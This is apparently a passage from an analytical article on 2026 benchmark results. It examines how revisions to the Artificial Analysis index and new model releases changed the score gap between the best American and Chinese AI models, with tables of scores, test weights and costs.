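All those steps were expensive. An agent resends the whole history of a task at each step, so if every step adds a similar amount of text, *n* steps require the model to read about

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

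times that amount. Going from 14 steps to 64 then multiplies the input by about 20. The Decoder reports an actual increase of 15 times. This helped push the cost of an index task up to $1.14, despite the lower token prices. Kimi K3 scored one point higher for $0.86.

Alibaba also lost much of the benefit it had in May from a model that often declined to answer instead of guessing. Qwen3.8-Max answered about 31% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, about the same as before, but its hallucination rate rose from 23% to 40%. That is about 700 more wrong answers across 6,000 questions, with hardly any more right ones.

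With the weights of version 4.1, this lowered the model's score by about 0.7 index points, which was most of its deficit to Kimi K3. With version 4.0's weights, the loss would have been 1.1 points. Moonshot's hallucination rate also rose that summer, but Kimi K3 got many more answers right. For customers who want a model that declines to answer instead of guessing, Qwen3.8-Max was worse than its predecessor, though the headline score didn't show it.

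### When the gap widened

This table shows the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model after Alibaba's release in May. Bold rows mark changes to the tests. In every other row, the gap changed because of new models.

| Date | What changed | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max | 60.2 | 56.6 | 3.6 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56.6 | 4.8 |
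| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | about 65 | 56.6 | about 8 |
| **16 June** | **Version 4.1** | **60** | **46** | **14** |
| mid-June | GLM-5.2 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 57 | 4 |
| **6 August** | **Version 4.1.1** | **63** | **60** | **3** |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| **September** | **Versions 4.2 and 4.3** | **53** | **44** | **9** |
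| by late October | Kimi K3.1 Pro and others | – | – | 3 |
| **27 October** | **Version 5.0** | **58** | **46** | **12** |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 46 | 13 |
| late November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The 65 for Claude Fable 5 is an estimate, based on an Artificial Analysis headline that put it nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model. GLM-5.2 was only five points behind Claude Opus 4.8, the best model people could use in mid-June. The score for Claude Opus 5 comes from a July article by Artificial Analysis (2026), and the score for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from a September one (2026).

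Across all the rows, changes to the tests widened the gap by a total of 16 to 17 points, while new models narrowed it by about two. Chinese labs almost caught up in July, in August and again in October.

This sum shows when the gap moved, but not how much each side improved. Artificial Analysis revises the index when the leading models all score near the top of the old tests, and the harder tests spread their scores out again. A point on version 5.0 therefore represents a different amount of ability from a point on version 4.0. The six points that Claude Fable 5.2 added in November might have been only two or three on the tests used in May.

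The best Chinese model was three points behind on version 4.3 of the index and 12 points behind on version 5.0. This was the largest single jump in the gap, and it had nothing to do with the labs' chips or workflow.

### What version 5.0 measured

Artificial Analysis (2026) called version 5.0 its biggest upgrade since January. It has nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%. The current version, 5.0.1, has the same tests and weights:

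| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a code change written by the model. In Terminal-Bench-Science, the model carries out research tasks on a command line. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

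Four tests account for nearly all of the 12 points between Claude Opus 5.5, which led on the day of the release, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 28% or less | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2 | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The two models scored about the same on the other five tests combined. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model.

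The Chinese models seem to have fallen back because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was weaker at hard science and at changing large pieces of software, and the older tests had too few such tasks to show it. Most of the index now rests on private questions or answers, but the results offer little support for the idea that the models fell back because their makers could no longer train on the questions. The two tests with the widest gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are both public, and they accounted for almost seven of the 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also behind on FrontierCode and CritPt, which are private.

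Artificial Analysis also selected harder problems. The index uses only 40 of the 70 problems in the physics test CritPt v2, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This makes it easier to tell the leading models apart, but it also makes the differences between their scores look larger. Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro differ by 16 points on the 40 problems, but would differ by only nine on all 70 if both always solved the easy ones.

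The revision also changed the order of American models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied at 53 in September. On version 5.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49, according to Google DeepMind's results table for its Gemini 4 models. GLM-5.3 dropped from 44 to 32, so it trailed GPT-6 Astra by 25 points instead of nine.

Effort settings also matter more in the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at max effort but only 35 at low, and max effort costs about ten times as much, at $10.04 per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at 57 at max and 43 at low. The headline gap compares American models at their most expensive settings with the best Chinese model, so it may be smaller for a customer who can't pay $10 per task, though OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27.

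### The position at the end of the year

Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in late November with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on 17 November, so its score must be between Gemini 4 Carbon's and Fable 5.2's, roughly 59 to 65. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was slightly ahead of Carbon. In early September, Artificial Analysis had ranked Google seventh among the labs, behind both Moonshot and Z.ai.

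Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 43, three points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at the time, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Alibaba kept the model's weights closed, three months after publishing those of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba trailed Moonshot by about as much as it had led in May, but the tests were so different that comparing the two gaps is of little use.

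The other Chinese labs were further back. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 32 when version 5.0 came out, less than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The two Chinese models scored highest among models with downloadable weights, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Measured in months, the American lead changed much less than the 18 points suggest. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On Epoch's index, Qwen3.7-Max was about six months behind in May. The best Chinese model may have been closer than GLM-5.3, which was well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on version 5.0.

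The date method used earlier gives only a minimum for Alibaba's lag. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and scores 49 on version 5.0, above the 43 that Qwen4-Max scored in mid-November. Alibaba was therefore at least two and a half months behind, compared with three months in May. Older American models may also score above 43, which would make the lag longer.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months, and gives two reasons. The US government has made it harder for Chinese labs to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American labs have also made it harder to train a rival model on their models' output. Both changes could slow the next Chinese releases, but they can't explain why the gap grew from three points to 12 when version 5.0 replaced version 4.3.

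The gap has not narrowed since May. Fable 5.2's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large to be explained by effort settings or chance, and the new tests are closer to the work that people pay for. But much of the difference probably existed in May, on tasks that version 4.0 didn't include, so the increase from 3.6 points to 18 in six months overstates how far Chinese labs fell behind in that time.
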